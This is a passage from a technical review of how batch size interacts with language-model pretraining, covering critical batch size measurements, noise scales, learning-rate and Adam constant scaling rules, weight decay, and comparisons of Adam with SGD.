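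The result depends on the training settings, though. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 for part of a run, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then went back to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A measurement therefore only means something if the learning rate is close to its best value. They also tried to adapt the noise scale to Adam by dividing each gradient entry by Adam's $\sqrt{v}$, with mixed results. (Naganuma and colleagues have since proposed noise scales designed for sign descent.)

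### Why the limit depends on the task and the optimiser

Shallue and colleagues ran the most thorough early experiments on this question, using SGD with and without momentum. According to the summary in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019), doubling the batch at first halves the number of steps needed on every task, and then the returns diminish. The batch size at which returns start to diminish depends on the dataset, the network and the optimiser, and is larger with momentum.

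Zhang, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to Adam and used a toy problem, the noisy quadratic model, to explain the differences between optimisers. The loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i w_i^2$, so each weight has its own curvature $h_i$ and a best value of 0. Each gradient entry carries noise with variance $c_i/B$. After $t$ steps of SGD, the expected loss from weight $i$, which starts at $\ell_i(0)$, is

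$$(1-\eta h_i)^{2t}\,\ell_i(0) \;+\; \left[1-(1-\eta h_i)^{2t}\right]\frac{\eta\, c_i}{2B(2-\eta h_i)}.$$

The term with $\ell_i(0)$ is what remains of the initial error, and the batch size does not affect how fast it decays. The rest comes from noise, which keeps pushing the weight away from its best value. This part rises towards a limit, which sets a floor on the error. A higher learning rate, up to $1/h_i$, speeds up the decay but raises the floor. The floor is inversely proportional to the batch size.

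Preconditioning rescales the gradient before each step so that weights with low curvature move further. In the toy problem, a preconditioned optimiser divides each gradient entry by $h_i^p$, where $p=0$ is SGD and $p=1$ corrects fully for curvature. If the largest curvature is $\kappa$ times the smallest, preconditioning speeds up the slowest weight by a factor of about $\kappa^p$, but it magnifies the noise along with the signal.

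In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures 1 and 0.001, SGD at a learning rate of 1 needed about 690 steps to bring the flatter weight halfway to its target. If the noise variances equal the curvatures, as Zhang, Li and colleagues assumed in their simulations, the noise floor for that weight is $0.00025/B$. With full preconditioning, the weight on average reaches its target in one step, but the floor is $0.5/B$, or 2,000 times as high. With a small batch, the optimiser has to lower its learning rate to get below that floor and so loses much of its speed, but a large enough batch lowers the floor without slowing the optimiser. A preconditioned optimiser therefore keeps benefiting from larger batches beyond the size at which SGD stops benefiting.

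Their experiments on real networks agreed. They trained five architectures on image and language tasks and tuned each optimiser separately at each batch size. K-FAC, a method with a more elaborate preconditioner than Adam's, had the largest critical batch size every time. Adam came next, then SGD with momentum, then plain SGD. The differences were clearest for the one language model, a two-layer Transformer. In some cases Adam and K-FAC also needed fewer steps than SGD at the smallest batch sizes.

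This is a more direct reason to pair Adam with large batches than anything in the single-step derivation. However, the toy optimiser uses a fixed scaling based on each weight's actual curvature, while Adam sets its scaling from past gradients. The model therefore explains Adam's larger range only to the extent that the size of a weight's past gradients reflects the curvature.

### More data allows larger batches, but bigger models don't

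The early studies left open whether larger language models can use larger batches. Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training text together, so ordinary training runs can't separate their effects. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues varied the two independently in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They used Adam to train Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4, a dataset of cleaned web text, in batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens each.

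Their critical batch size is the size at which training needs 20% more tokens than at the most efficient batch size to reach the same loss. To measure it for each model, they first trained with 256 sequences per batch on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio usually considered the best use of computing power, and took the final loss as the target. They then counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach that target and fitted the curve $S = a + b/B$, which has the same form as the trade-off formula with $a = S_{\min}$ and $b = E_{\min}$.

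A conventional learning-rate schedule has to end at a step chosen in advance, but nobody knows beforehand when a run will reach the target. They therefore kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. In their tests, this matched a standard cosine schedule, especially at large batch sizes.

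Their fits give the following values, converted here to tokens:

| Model size | Tokens in the reference run | Critical batch size, sequences | Critical batch size, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 745 | 0.38 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 955 | 0.49 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 1,394 | 0.71 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 1,889 | 0.97 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 2,533 | 1.30 million |

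With the threshold at twice the minimum number of tokens, the same fit for the largest model would give 5.7 million.

Model size and token count grow together in this table, so the researchers ran two more sets of experiments to separate their effects. In the first, they set the targets for all models at 3.1 billion tokens. The critical batch size then grew only as the 0.087th power of model size, or about 6% for each doubling. In the second, they kept the model at 302 million weights and varied the amount of text from 0.28 to 4 times the usual amount for that size. The critical batch size then grew as the 0.47th power of the number of tokens, or about 39% for each doubling. Nearly all the growth in the table therefore comes from the increase in tokens.

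They explain this with separate arguments for model size and data. As a network gets wider under a suitable parameterisation, its training curve approaches a limit, so past a certain width, widening it further does not change its behaviour at any batch size. For data, they analysed SGD on linear regression. With a fixed number of examples, the final error depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and in the cases where noise matters most, the best ratio falls as the data grows. Either a lower learning rate or a larger batch reduces the ratio, but the larger batch takes fewer steps, so the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. In problems where the initial error dominates, the critical batch size stays at one example. This analysis covers SGD, so for Adam it only makes the measured trend plausible.

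### The fitted law and its units

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues summarise the effect of data as $B^* = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$. Later papers, including *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), have quoted this formula with both $B^*$ and $D$ in tokens. This gives a batch of 1.6 million tokens for a 20-billion-token run and 10 million for a one-trillion-token run.

The original paper's forecasts don't fit that reading. They list a critical batch size of 2,833 for 30 billion tokens and 4,973 for 100 billion, and the formula produces these values only if $D$ is in millions of tokens and $B^*$ in sequences of 512 tokens. The caption of the forecasts gives $D$ in billions, which doesn't fit either. In the right units, the critical batch size is about 1.2 million tokens for a run of 20 billion and 7.5 million for a run of one trillion. The usual reading gives values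 about 30% too high. That error is small compared with the uncertainty of the second figure, which is extrapolated to a run 40 times longer than the longest in the table.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found nearly the same exponent, 0.462, with a different method, dataset and architecture. They used AdamW with weight decay and a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. At each batch size they trained for several token budgets, fitted a curve of loss against tokens, and used it to estimate how many tokens that batch size would need to reach a given loss. They set the threshold at twice the minimum number of tokens. Including their larger runs in the fit raised the exponent to about 0.5. They too found that model size made no difference.

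The two teams used largely different methods, so their agreement on the exponent is good evidence for it. With this exponent, a run on 100 times as much text can use a batch about 9 to 10 times as large with the same relative loss of efficiency. The number of steps still grows about tenfold, so the run takes longer even with as many GPUs as the critical batch size allows.

The result also affects the choice of model size. Since the limit depends on the amount of text, a small model trained on a lot of text can use more GPUs in parallel than a large model trained on less. Bergsma and colleagues found that at large batch sizes, models with 266 million weights trained on 80 tokens per weight needed less compute and less time to train than models with 610 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight.

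### When a smaller batch also costs tokens

In practice, the loss gets worse at very small batch sizes as well as at large ones, although the trade-off formula predicts that a run needs fewer tokens the smaller the batch, down to a single example. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million weights on about 12 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, with weight decay tuned for each. The final loss was 2.579 at 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 at 252, 2.592 at 1,008 and 2.891 at 8,064.

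The lowest point of such a curve is the optimal batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this from the critical batch size, which concerns the balance between time and data rather than only the final loss. Bergsma and colleagues found that the optimal batch size grew more slowly with data than the critical batch size did, at about $D^{0.4}$. A developer with enough GPUs has reason to exceed the optimal batch size, because a somewhat larger batch requires few extra tokens and saves many steps.

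*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a three-term scaling law that describes large batches and also allows an optimal batch size above one. Under this law, too, the number of steps needed to reach a target loss at a given batch size depends on the data and hardly at all on the model size.

How flat the curve is near its lowest point seems to vary with the set-up. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a sweep at 10.4 billion tokens in which the best loss stayed within 0.001 for batches from 256,000 to 1 million tokens and within 0.004 at 2 million, and concludes that all these sizes are below the critical batch size. The 2024 fit, however, gives a 20% threshold of about 0.9 million for that budget. The different optimisation method may tolerate larger batches. The two criteria may also not match, because a small difference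 in loss can correspond to a sizeable difference in tokens.

### Measuring the limit from a checkpoint

All these measurements take many complete training runs, and each gives a single critical batch size for a whole run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that needed less compute and also showed how the critical batch size changes during training. They worked with OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, whose developers have published the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

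Their method is to branch off from a checkpoint:

1. Start several copies of the run from the same checkpoint, each with a different multiple $k$ of a base batch size. The base was 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens, and $k$ went up to 8.
2. Multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, a common rule for Adam.
3. Train every copy on 2 billion tokens and compare the smoothed losses.
4. Take the largest batch whose loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

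Measured this way, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training for both models, then rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 16.8 million tokens. The two models' curves looked alike, which fits the earlier finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch size. This pattern suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it later. The researchers trained OLMo 1B this way with 43% fewer steps.

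The paper is inconsistent about when the curve levels off. It says the rapid growth happens within the first "50k tokens", which is only about 12 documents. The researchers almost certainly meant 50,000 steps, because they list their checkpoints in steps. At the models' standard batch sizes, that is roughly 100 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 200 billion for OLMo 7B. Elsewhere, they read the OLMo 1B curve as reaching 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens and 4,096 by 503 billion. On that reading, the limit was still doubling well after 50,000 steps, and the curve levelled off late.

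At the same checkpoints, the gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the branched measurements. It followed a similar course over time for OLMo 1B but not for OLMo 7B. The agreement was much worse than for the LSTM in 2018. A developer who relied on the noise scale would have chosen a needlessly small batch and trained much more slowly. One possible reason for the gap, which Merrill and colleagues did not test, is the oscillation that McCandlish and colleagues described. Movement back and forth in sharply curved directions lengthens the gradient, and so shrinks the noise scale, without contributing much to progress.

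### How far to trust the branched measurements

Merrill and colleagues say they chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily. It is generous late in training. From a checkpoint at 200 billion tokens, a branch of 2 billion tokens adds 1% to the training data. If the loss falls with roughly the 0.28th power of the number of tokens, as in the fit by Bergsma and colleagues, 1% more data lowers a loss of 2.6 by at most 0.007. A branch whose loss stayed flat would therefore still pass. At that stage the test can detect whether a larger batch disrupts training, but it can hardly detect whether the model learns less from each token.

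Near the start of training, when the loss is falling fast, the same tolerance is strict. Part of the measured growth may come from this difference, but not all of it can, because the experiments with fixed target losses also showed that the limit grows with the amount of data.

The method also assumes that if a larger batch has caught up after 2 billion tokens, it will stay level for the rest of the run, which Merrill and colleagues call local recovery. At 4,096 documents per batch, 2 billion tokens is only about 120 steps. A deficit too small to notice in that time could add up over a run of 600 billion tokens, which is 300 times as long. The test could also fail a batch that would have recovered with more time, because changing the batch size disturbs the optimiser's running averages and briefly raises the loss. For this reason the researchers regard their window as conservative.

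They also tried to derive the square-root law for whole runs from their curves. If the limit at each moment grew as the square root of the tokens processed so far, its average over a run would be two thirds of the final value and would follow the same law. If it grew only logarithmically, the average would too. Their measurements don't settle whether the growth is square-root or logarithmic. The difference matters most for the longest runs, because if the limit plateaus, a run of 15 trillion tokens can use batches hardly larger than a run of one trillion can.

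If the power law continues instead, the 2024 fit gives a critical batch size of about 27 million tokens for a run of 15.1 trillion tokens, the length of K2-Horizon's. An exponent of 0.5 beyond the measured range would make it about 33 million. K2-Horizon's batch of 33.6 million tokens is close to both figures, so by this estimate the run used perhaps a fifth to a quarter more tokens than it would have at the most efficient batch size, but took far fewer steps. However, the estimate extends the fit to a run 600 times longer than any in the table, and to a mixture-of-experts model, a type the experiments did not include.

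## How learning rate and Adam's averaging constants change with batch size

Anyone comparing batch sizes must decide whether and how to adjust the other settings. In the measurements above, McCandlish and colleagues searched for a new learning rate at every batch size, while Merrill and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the batch size. Repeating the search takes too much compute for a large run, so developers use scaling rules to adapt settings found at one batch size to another. The best-known rules raise SGD's learning rate in proportion to the batch size and Adam's in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

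### Linear for SGD, square root for Adam

Suppose the batch grows by a factor of $k$ while the token budget stays the same, so that one large step replaces $k$ small ones. Over $k$ small SGD steps, a weight with true gradient $G$ moves by about $k\eta G$, as long as the gradient hardly changes along the way. Each step also adds noise with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$, which makes $k\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ in total. One large step with learning rate $\eta'$ moves the weight by $\eta' G$ and adds noise with variance $\eta'^2\sigma^2/(kB)$. Choosing $\eta' = k\eta$ matches both quantities:

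$$\eta' G = k\eta G, \qquad \frac{(k\eta)^2\sigma^2}{kB} = \frac{k\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}.$$

For a few years, researchers wrongly believed that theory supported a square-root rule for SGD too, as Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. Multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when the batch is $k$ times larger keeps the noise in a single step constant. But the run then has $1/k$ as many steps, so the weights cover only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the distance they would cover with the original batch size.

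Adam divides the gradient by $\sqrt{v}$. If the noise is much larger than the true gradient, the squared batch gradient averages about $\sigma^2/B$, so $\sqrt{v}$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. Adam then behaves like SGD with a learning rate of $\eta\sqrt{B}/\sigma$. When the batch grows by a factor of $k$, this effective rate has to grow by the same factor. Since $\sqrt{B}$ grows by $\sqrt{k}$, $\eta$ only has to grow by $\sqrt{k}$. With a batch 16 times larger, for instance, the noise and therefore Adam's denominator shrink fourfold, so raising $\eta$ fourfold makes the effective rate 16 times larger.

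The argument fails once the noise no longer dominates. Adam then behaves much like sign descent, moving each weight by about $\eta$ whatever the batch size, so one step can replace $k$ steps only if $\eta$ is multiplied by $k$. But long steps overshoot where the loss curves, which is also why the best learning rate in the earlier single-step formula for SGD levels off at large batch sizes.

*Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives the same exponents in a different way. It takes convergence bounds, which limit how far training can be from a solution after a given number of steps, and finds the learning rate that minimises the bound. At a fixed token budget, that rate grows with the square root of the batch size for adaptive methods and linearly for SGD.

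### The full rule for Adam

Malladi and colleagues also worked out what should happen to Adam's other constants. They approximate training by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), in which the weights move continuously under a steady drift and random noise. They then ask which settings leave the equation unchanged when the batch grows by $k$. The answer for Adam is

$$\eta' = \sqrt{k}\,\eta, \qquad 1-\beta_1' = k(1-\beta_1), \qquad 1-\beta_2' = k(1-\beta_2), \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

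The changes to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ keep the amount of data in each running average constant. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam averages gradients over about 10 steps. If each step processes twice as much text, 5 steps cover the same amount, which corresponds to $\beta_1 = 0.8$. When the batch grows by a factor of $k$, $\sqrt{v}$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so $\epsilon$ has to shrink too or it would become a larger part of the denominator.

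Their theorem shows that, after the two runs have processed equal amounts of data, the expected values of smooth functions of the weights and running averages differ by at most $C(1+k)\eta^2$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on $\eta$. The guarantee therefore weakens as the learning rate or the jump in batch size grows. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, a constant learning rate, noise that dominates the gradient and is not heavy-tailed, and two runs that are in the same state after an initial phase. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that the rule changes the equation's initial condition, though not the equation itself.

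The rule also worked in experiments that went beyond these assumptions. When Malladi and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, accuracy varied by at most 1.5 percentage points for batches of between 256 and 32,768 images. RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type language model, reached almost the same validation loss at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 sequences. On a smaller image dataset, scaling all four constants gave better results than scaling only some of them.

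The rule cannot be applied to the usual settings for language models over such a wide range, however:

| Increase in batch size | $\beta_1$, starting from 0.9 | $\beta_2$, starting from 0.95 | $\beta_2$, starting from 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 8 times | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.992 |
| 16 times | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.984 |
| 32 times | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.968 |

A negative $\beta_1$ makes no sense as an averaging constant, because an average that covers 10 small steps would have to cover less than one large step. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with unusually long averages. Their small GPT model had $\beta_1 = 0.9875$ at a batch size of 1,024 sequences, so the rule lowered it to the usual 0.9 only at 8,192, the largest batch they tried.

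Using $\beta^k$ instead of $1-k(1-\beta)$ gives nearly the same value when $\beta$ is close to 1 and never gives a negative one. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $k = 16$, the result is 0.19, which is valid but removes nearly all the momentum. The small-step approximation behind the rule also no longer holds at this setting.

### What experiments find for the learning rate

Several experiments on language models support an exponent near one half. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that the best AdamW learning rate carried over between batch sizes under the square-root rule but not without it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports that the best learning rate grew as $B^{0.558}$ for a model with 208 million weights, trained with MuonH rather than Adam.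 MuonH is a version of Muon that holds the norm of each weight matrix fixed. Between 256,000 and 2 million tokens per batch, the fitted learning rate rises 3.2-fold, compared with 2.8-fold under the square-root rule and 8-fold under the linear rule. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) gives an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 for Scion, an optimiser related to Muon.

Other results give exponents far from one half. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tuned Adam on a model with 30 million weights and found that the best learning rate rose only about threefold as the batch grew from 1 to 1,024 sequences, whereas the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise. A threefold rise corresponds to an exponent of about 0.16, but this estimate cannot be very precise because almost every learning rate they tried at batch size one gave nearly the same loss.

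Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) ran the broadest test of such rules in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They used Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for everything else, tuned the settings at 128,000 tokens per batch, and transferred them to larger batches with 216 rules. The rules combined constant, square-root or linear scaling of the learning rates and weight decay with constant or shortened averages. All runs processed 1.7 billion tokens. Square-root scaling of the learning rates worked best for batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but constant learning rates worked best at 1 and 2 million. With batches of 1 million tokens or more, the two rules the researchers derived from theory did worse than leaving all the settings unchanged. On an image task, however, the square-root rule did best.

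Their explanation is that different directions in weight space need different exponents. For a single weight under sign descent with momentum, they found that the best exponent rose from about one half towards one as the ratio of squared curvature to noise variance increased. A language model's weights span a wide range of this ratio, so a single learning rate cannot suit them all.

To test this on a real model, they took checkpoints from a run with 128,000 tokens per batch and continued training with updates that imitated batches of 2 million, using the square-root rule. This raised the loss. They then repeated the experiment but kept small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions. For branches started during most of the run, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the increase in loss over the next 1,024 small-batch steps. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random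 directions changed that increase by at most 3%. Much of the damage from a wrong exponent therefore seems to come from a tiny number of directions, although the effect disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the exponent can exceed one half when the batch size jumps during a run. The average of squared gradients reflects the old, noisier batches for a while, so Adam's denominator doesn't shrink immediately, and Adam briefly behaves more like SGD.

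### Whether the best learning rate can fall

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* that, for sign-like methods, the best learning rate rises and then falls as the batch grows. They start from the same quadratic approximation of the loss as McCandlish and colleagues, but replace the gradient with its sign.

Let $f$ stand for how reliably the signs of a batch gradient agree with the true ones, from 0 for random signs to 1 for perfect agreement. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{B}$ while noise dominates. The expected progress from a step is proportional to $f$. The penalty for curvature has a constant part, because every weight moves by $\eta$ even when its sign is random, and a part proportional to $f^2$, because reliable signs make the weights move together and overshoot together. The best learning rate is therefore proportional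 to $f/(f^2+\gamma)$, with a constant $\gamma$, and this expression has a peak. In terms of the batch size, it becomes

$$\eta_{\text{best}}(B) = \frac{2\,\eta_{\text{peak}}}{\sqrt{B_{\text{peak}}/B}+\sqrt{B/B_{\text{peak}}}}.$$

Far below the peak, this reduces to the square-root rule. At 4 times $B_{\text{peak}}$, the best learning rate is 20% below its highest value, and at 16 times it is 53% below. A separate calculation shows that when batches are so large that hardly any noise is left, the best rate settles at a constant, which may be higher than the rate at $B_{\text{peak}}$. Li and colleagues identify $B_{\text{peak}}$ with the critical batch size, so it should grow during training.

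They found falling learning rates on two image tasks and two language tasks, including a mixture-of-experts model with batches of 192,000 to 12 million tokens. But they trained each model to a chosen loss, continued for another 10 to 300 steps, and picked the learning rate that lowered the loss most. This method favours short-term progress, so the rate it picks may not be best over a whole run. On the smaller language model, a curve that rises and levels off also fitted the results well. The steady rise with MuonH does not contradict these findings, since all of those batches were apparently below the critical size.

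### Fixing the half-life of $\beta_2$ in tokens

Marek and colleagues propose a simpler rule for Adam's averages: leave $\beta_1$ at 0.9 and change only $\beta_2$. They measure the memory of an average by its half-life, the number of tokens after which the contribution of an old gradient has fallen by half. Keeping the half-life of the squared-gradient average fixed when the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$ means setting

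$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}.$$

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, old squared gradients lose half their influence in $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$ steps, or about 14 million tokens. At one sequence per batch, the rule gives $\beta_2 = 0.95^{1/512} \approx 0.9999$, and the half-life becomes about 6,900 steps, which is again 14 million tokens. If $\beta_2$ stayed at 0.95, the half-life would be only about 28,000 tokens, and Adam would set its step sizes from a handful of very noisy gradients.

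The formula from Malladi and colleagues also gives a $\beta_2$ of 0.9999 here, but the two rules differ on $\beta_1$, which Malladi's would raise to 0.9998. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) points out that tuning $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1$ fixed cannot show whether the two should change together. But Marek and colleagues tuned both along with the learning rate on their smallest model, and a $\beta_1$ of 0.9 worked well at every batch size. In tests by Dang and colleagues, the best overall rules for language and for images both left $\beta_1$ unchanged, and the language rule shortened the $\beta_2$ average as the batch grew.

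The small-model experiments covered batches from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. With tuned settings, training was stable at batch size one, and Adam reached its lowest loss there. In an earlier experiment, Xiao had tuned only the learning rate, and batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues repeated that experiment but rescaled $\beta_2$ and tuned nothing else, and the small batches did as well as the larger ones.

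They also trained two larger models. On one with 124 million weights, with tuned learning rates, Adam at batch size one matched AdamW at 512 sequences. On one with 1.3 billion weights and 10 billion training tokens, Adam at batch size one reached a lower loss than AdamW at 512. That comparison is weaker, because they couldn't afford to tune the learning rate and used the published GPT-3 settings for the large batch. (Plain SGD at batch size one roughly matched that baseline too, a result that the next section takes up.)

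The evidence for the rule is better for reducing the batch size than for raising it. The largest batch in the small-model experiments had 2.1 million tokens. Keeping the half-life fixed while increasing the batch from there to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 94.4 million tokens would lower $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to about 0.1, which is almost no averaging, whereas its developers used 0.95.

A fixed half-life may also be wrong when the run length changes. *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* (2026) sets $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and argues that the shared value should depend on how long the useful part of training lasts, because the same constant gives a memory that covers a larger fraction of a short run than of a long one.

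### The case against gradient accumulation

If small batches need no more tokens than large ones, gradient accumulation on a single GPU is wasteful, because a GPU that accumulates gradients over eight micro-batches could instead update the weights eight times with almost the same compute and without storing an accumulated gradient. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that gives the highest throughput in tokens per second. On one device, this batch may be only a few thousand tokens. They don't recommend batch size one, since batches of one or two sequences reduced their hardware utilisation by roughly 30% to 70%.

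They make an exception for training with several copies of the model when the connection between the copies is the bottleneck, since gradient accumulation then reduces the time GPUs spend waiting to exchange gradients. On a large cluster, the smallest efficient batch can be many millions of tokens, so the advice is consistent with the batch sizes of the largest runs.

### Weight decay

AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so an update fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Bergsma and colleagues, building on work by Wang and Aitchison, express this time as a share of the whole run. With a token budget $D$, the run has $D/B$ steps, and the share is

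$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}.$$

A run of 20 billion tokens with 1 million tokens per batch has 20,000 steps. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, updates fade over 10,000 steps, so $\tau = 0.5$. Raising the batch size to 4 million tokens with the same settings cuts the run to 5,000 steps and raises $\tau$ to 2. At a constant learning rate, weight decay then leaves 61% of the initial weights' contribution at the end of the run, compared with 14% for the smaller batch. Setting $\lambda = 0.4$ brings this back to 14%.

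Bergsma and colleagues tested this on the 610-million-weight model from the previous section. The best $\tau$ stayed about the same from 63 to 2,016 sequences per batch, so the best $\lambda$ grew in proportion to the batch size. The learning rate was harder to scale because training became unstable above a certain value. The table gives some of their validation losses. The untuned runs used $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate transferred from a smaller model.

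| Sequences per batch | Nothing tuned | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning the weight decay $\lambda$ gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate $\eta$ at six of the eight batch sizes the researchers tried. They conclude that developers should adjust $\lambda$ rather than $\eta$ when the batch size changes. The best $\tau$ also falls roughly as the inverse square root of tokens per weight, so a $\lambda$ tuned on a short run needs correcting for a long one even at the same batch size.

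Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended the SDE argument to AdamW and obtained a rule in which $\eta$ and $\lambda$ each grow by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. In both rules the product $\eta\lambda$ grows by a factor of $k$, so they give the same $\tau$ and differ only in how they divide the increase between $\eta$ and $\lambda$. If the software follows Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm, which doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, $\lambda$ itself has to grow by a factor of $k$.

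Like Bergsma's rule, Dang and colleagues' best single rule for language models kept learning rates constant and increased weight decay in proportion to the batch size, although it applied this decay to matrices trained with Muon. On their image task, the best rule left weight decay unchanged. They suggest that the image model may have been much closer to convergence than the language models.

### When only the batch size changes

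Changing only the batch size also changes how much text Adam's averages cover and how long weight decay takes to act. In the untuned column above, a batch of 63 sequences is 0.032 worse than one of 252. Tuning weight decay alone halves that difference. Part of the rest may come from $\beta_2$, which Bergsma and colleagues kept fixed. In Xiao's experiment, $\beta_2$ accounted for most of the small-batch penalty. The increase in loss at very small batch sizes, described in the previous section, may therefore be partly due to these settings.

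At the large-batch end, the untuned loss at 8,064 sequences is 0.360 above the best, and tuning weight decay reduces the gap only to 0.328. So most of the extra loss from large batches in that experiment remains after tuning either setting.

Applying a scaling rule doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Dang and colleagues found that the theoretical rules did worse than no scaling at the largest batch sizes, and they recommend tuning each optimiser separately at several batch sizes. Separate tuning is especially important when comparing Adam with SGD, because SGD has no $\beta_2$. Holding $\beta_2$ at 0.95 down to very small batches puts only Adam at a disadvantage, and could make SGD appear better at batch sizes where a well-tuned Adam would match it.

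## Adam and SGD compared across batch sizes

Since 2023, researchers have compared Adam and SGD on batches ranging from a single example to the whole dataset. Adam's lead on language tasks grows with batch size. At very small batch sizes, SGD does about as well and sometimes better, though whether it does better depends heavily on the choice of $\beta_2$.

### Training on the whole dataset at once

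Kunstner and colleagues tested whether Adam's advantage over SGD would disappear without gradient noise. They trained a two-layer Transformer on Penn Treebank, which has just under a million words, and a Transformer-XL on WikiText-2, which is about twice as large. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on SQuAD question answering, and trained two image classifiers for comparison. For each task they used five batch sizes, up to nearly the whole training set, and tuned a constant learning rate for each size.

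In full-batch training, which has no sampling noise, Adam still beat SGD by a wide margin on all three language tasks, and even Adam without momentum beat SGD with momentum.

A full-batch step takes far more compute than a small-batch one, so the full-batch runs had far fewer steps. On Penn Treebank, the run with 16 sequences per batch took 165,900 steps and the full-batch run 3,200. The optimisers were therefore also compared after similar numbers of steps. On Penn Treebank the counts matched closely, at 3,200 to 3,320 steps for every batch size, and Adam's lead still grew with batch size. The match was much worse on WikiText-2 (815 steps at the smallest batch, 320 at the largest) and on SQuAD (2,741 and 60). In later experiments, Adam's lead tended to shrink as training went on, so the smaller number of steps at large batch sizes may have widened the gap on those two tasks. The Penn Treebank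 result is therefore the clearest evidence that gradient noise is not the main cause of Adam's lead.

SGD's loss curves, plotted against steps, looked much the same at most batch sizes, so less noisy gradients hardly helped it. Adam reached a similar or lower loss in fewer steps when the batch was larger. Sign descent changed the most. It could be worse than SGD at small batch sizes but came close to Adam at full batch. The image tasks showed no such clear pattern, and on CIFAR-10 SGD gained as much from larger batches as Adam did.

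These experiments were small and measured training loss, often early in training. Penn Treebank, for example, has only about 0.93 million tokens, fewer than a single batch in any of the 2026 runs listed earlier.

### From 64 to 1,024 sequences

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD works well on language. They trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a web-text dataset, with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens. At 256 sequences they tried five learning rates, each without momentum and with momentum constants of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. At the other two sizes they tried three learning rates, shifted down or up. They kept Adam's $\beta_2$ at 0.95.

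The results are in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. The last column converts the difference in perplexity back into loss.

| Batch size, sequences | Batch size, tokens | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32,768 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
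| 256 | 131,072 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 524,288 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

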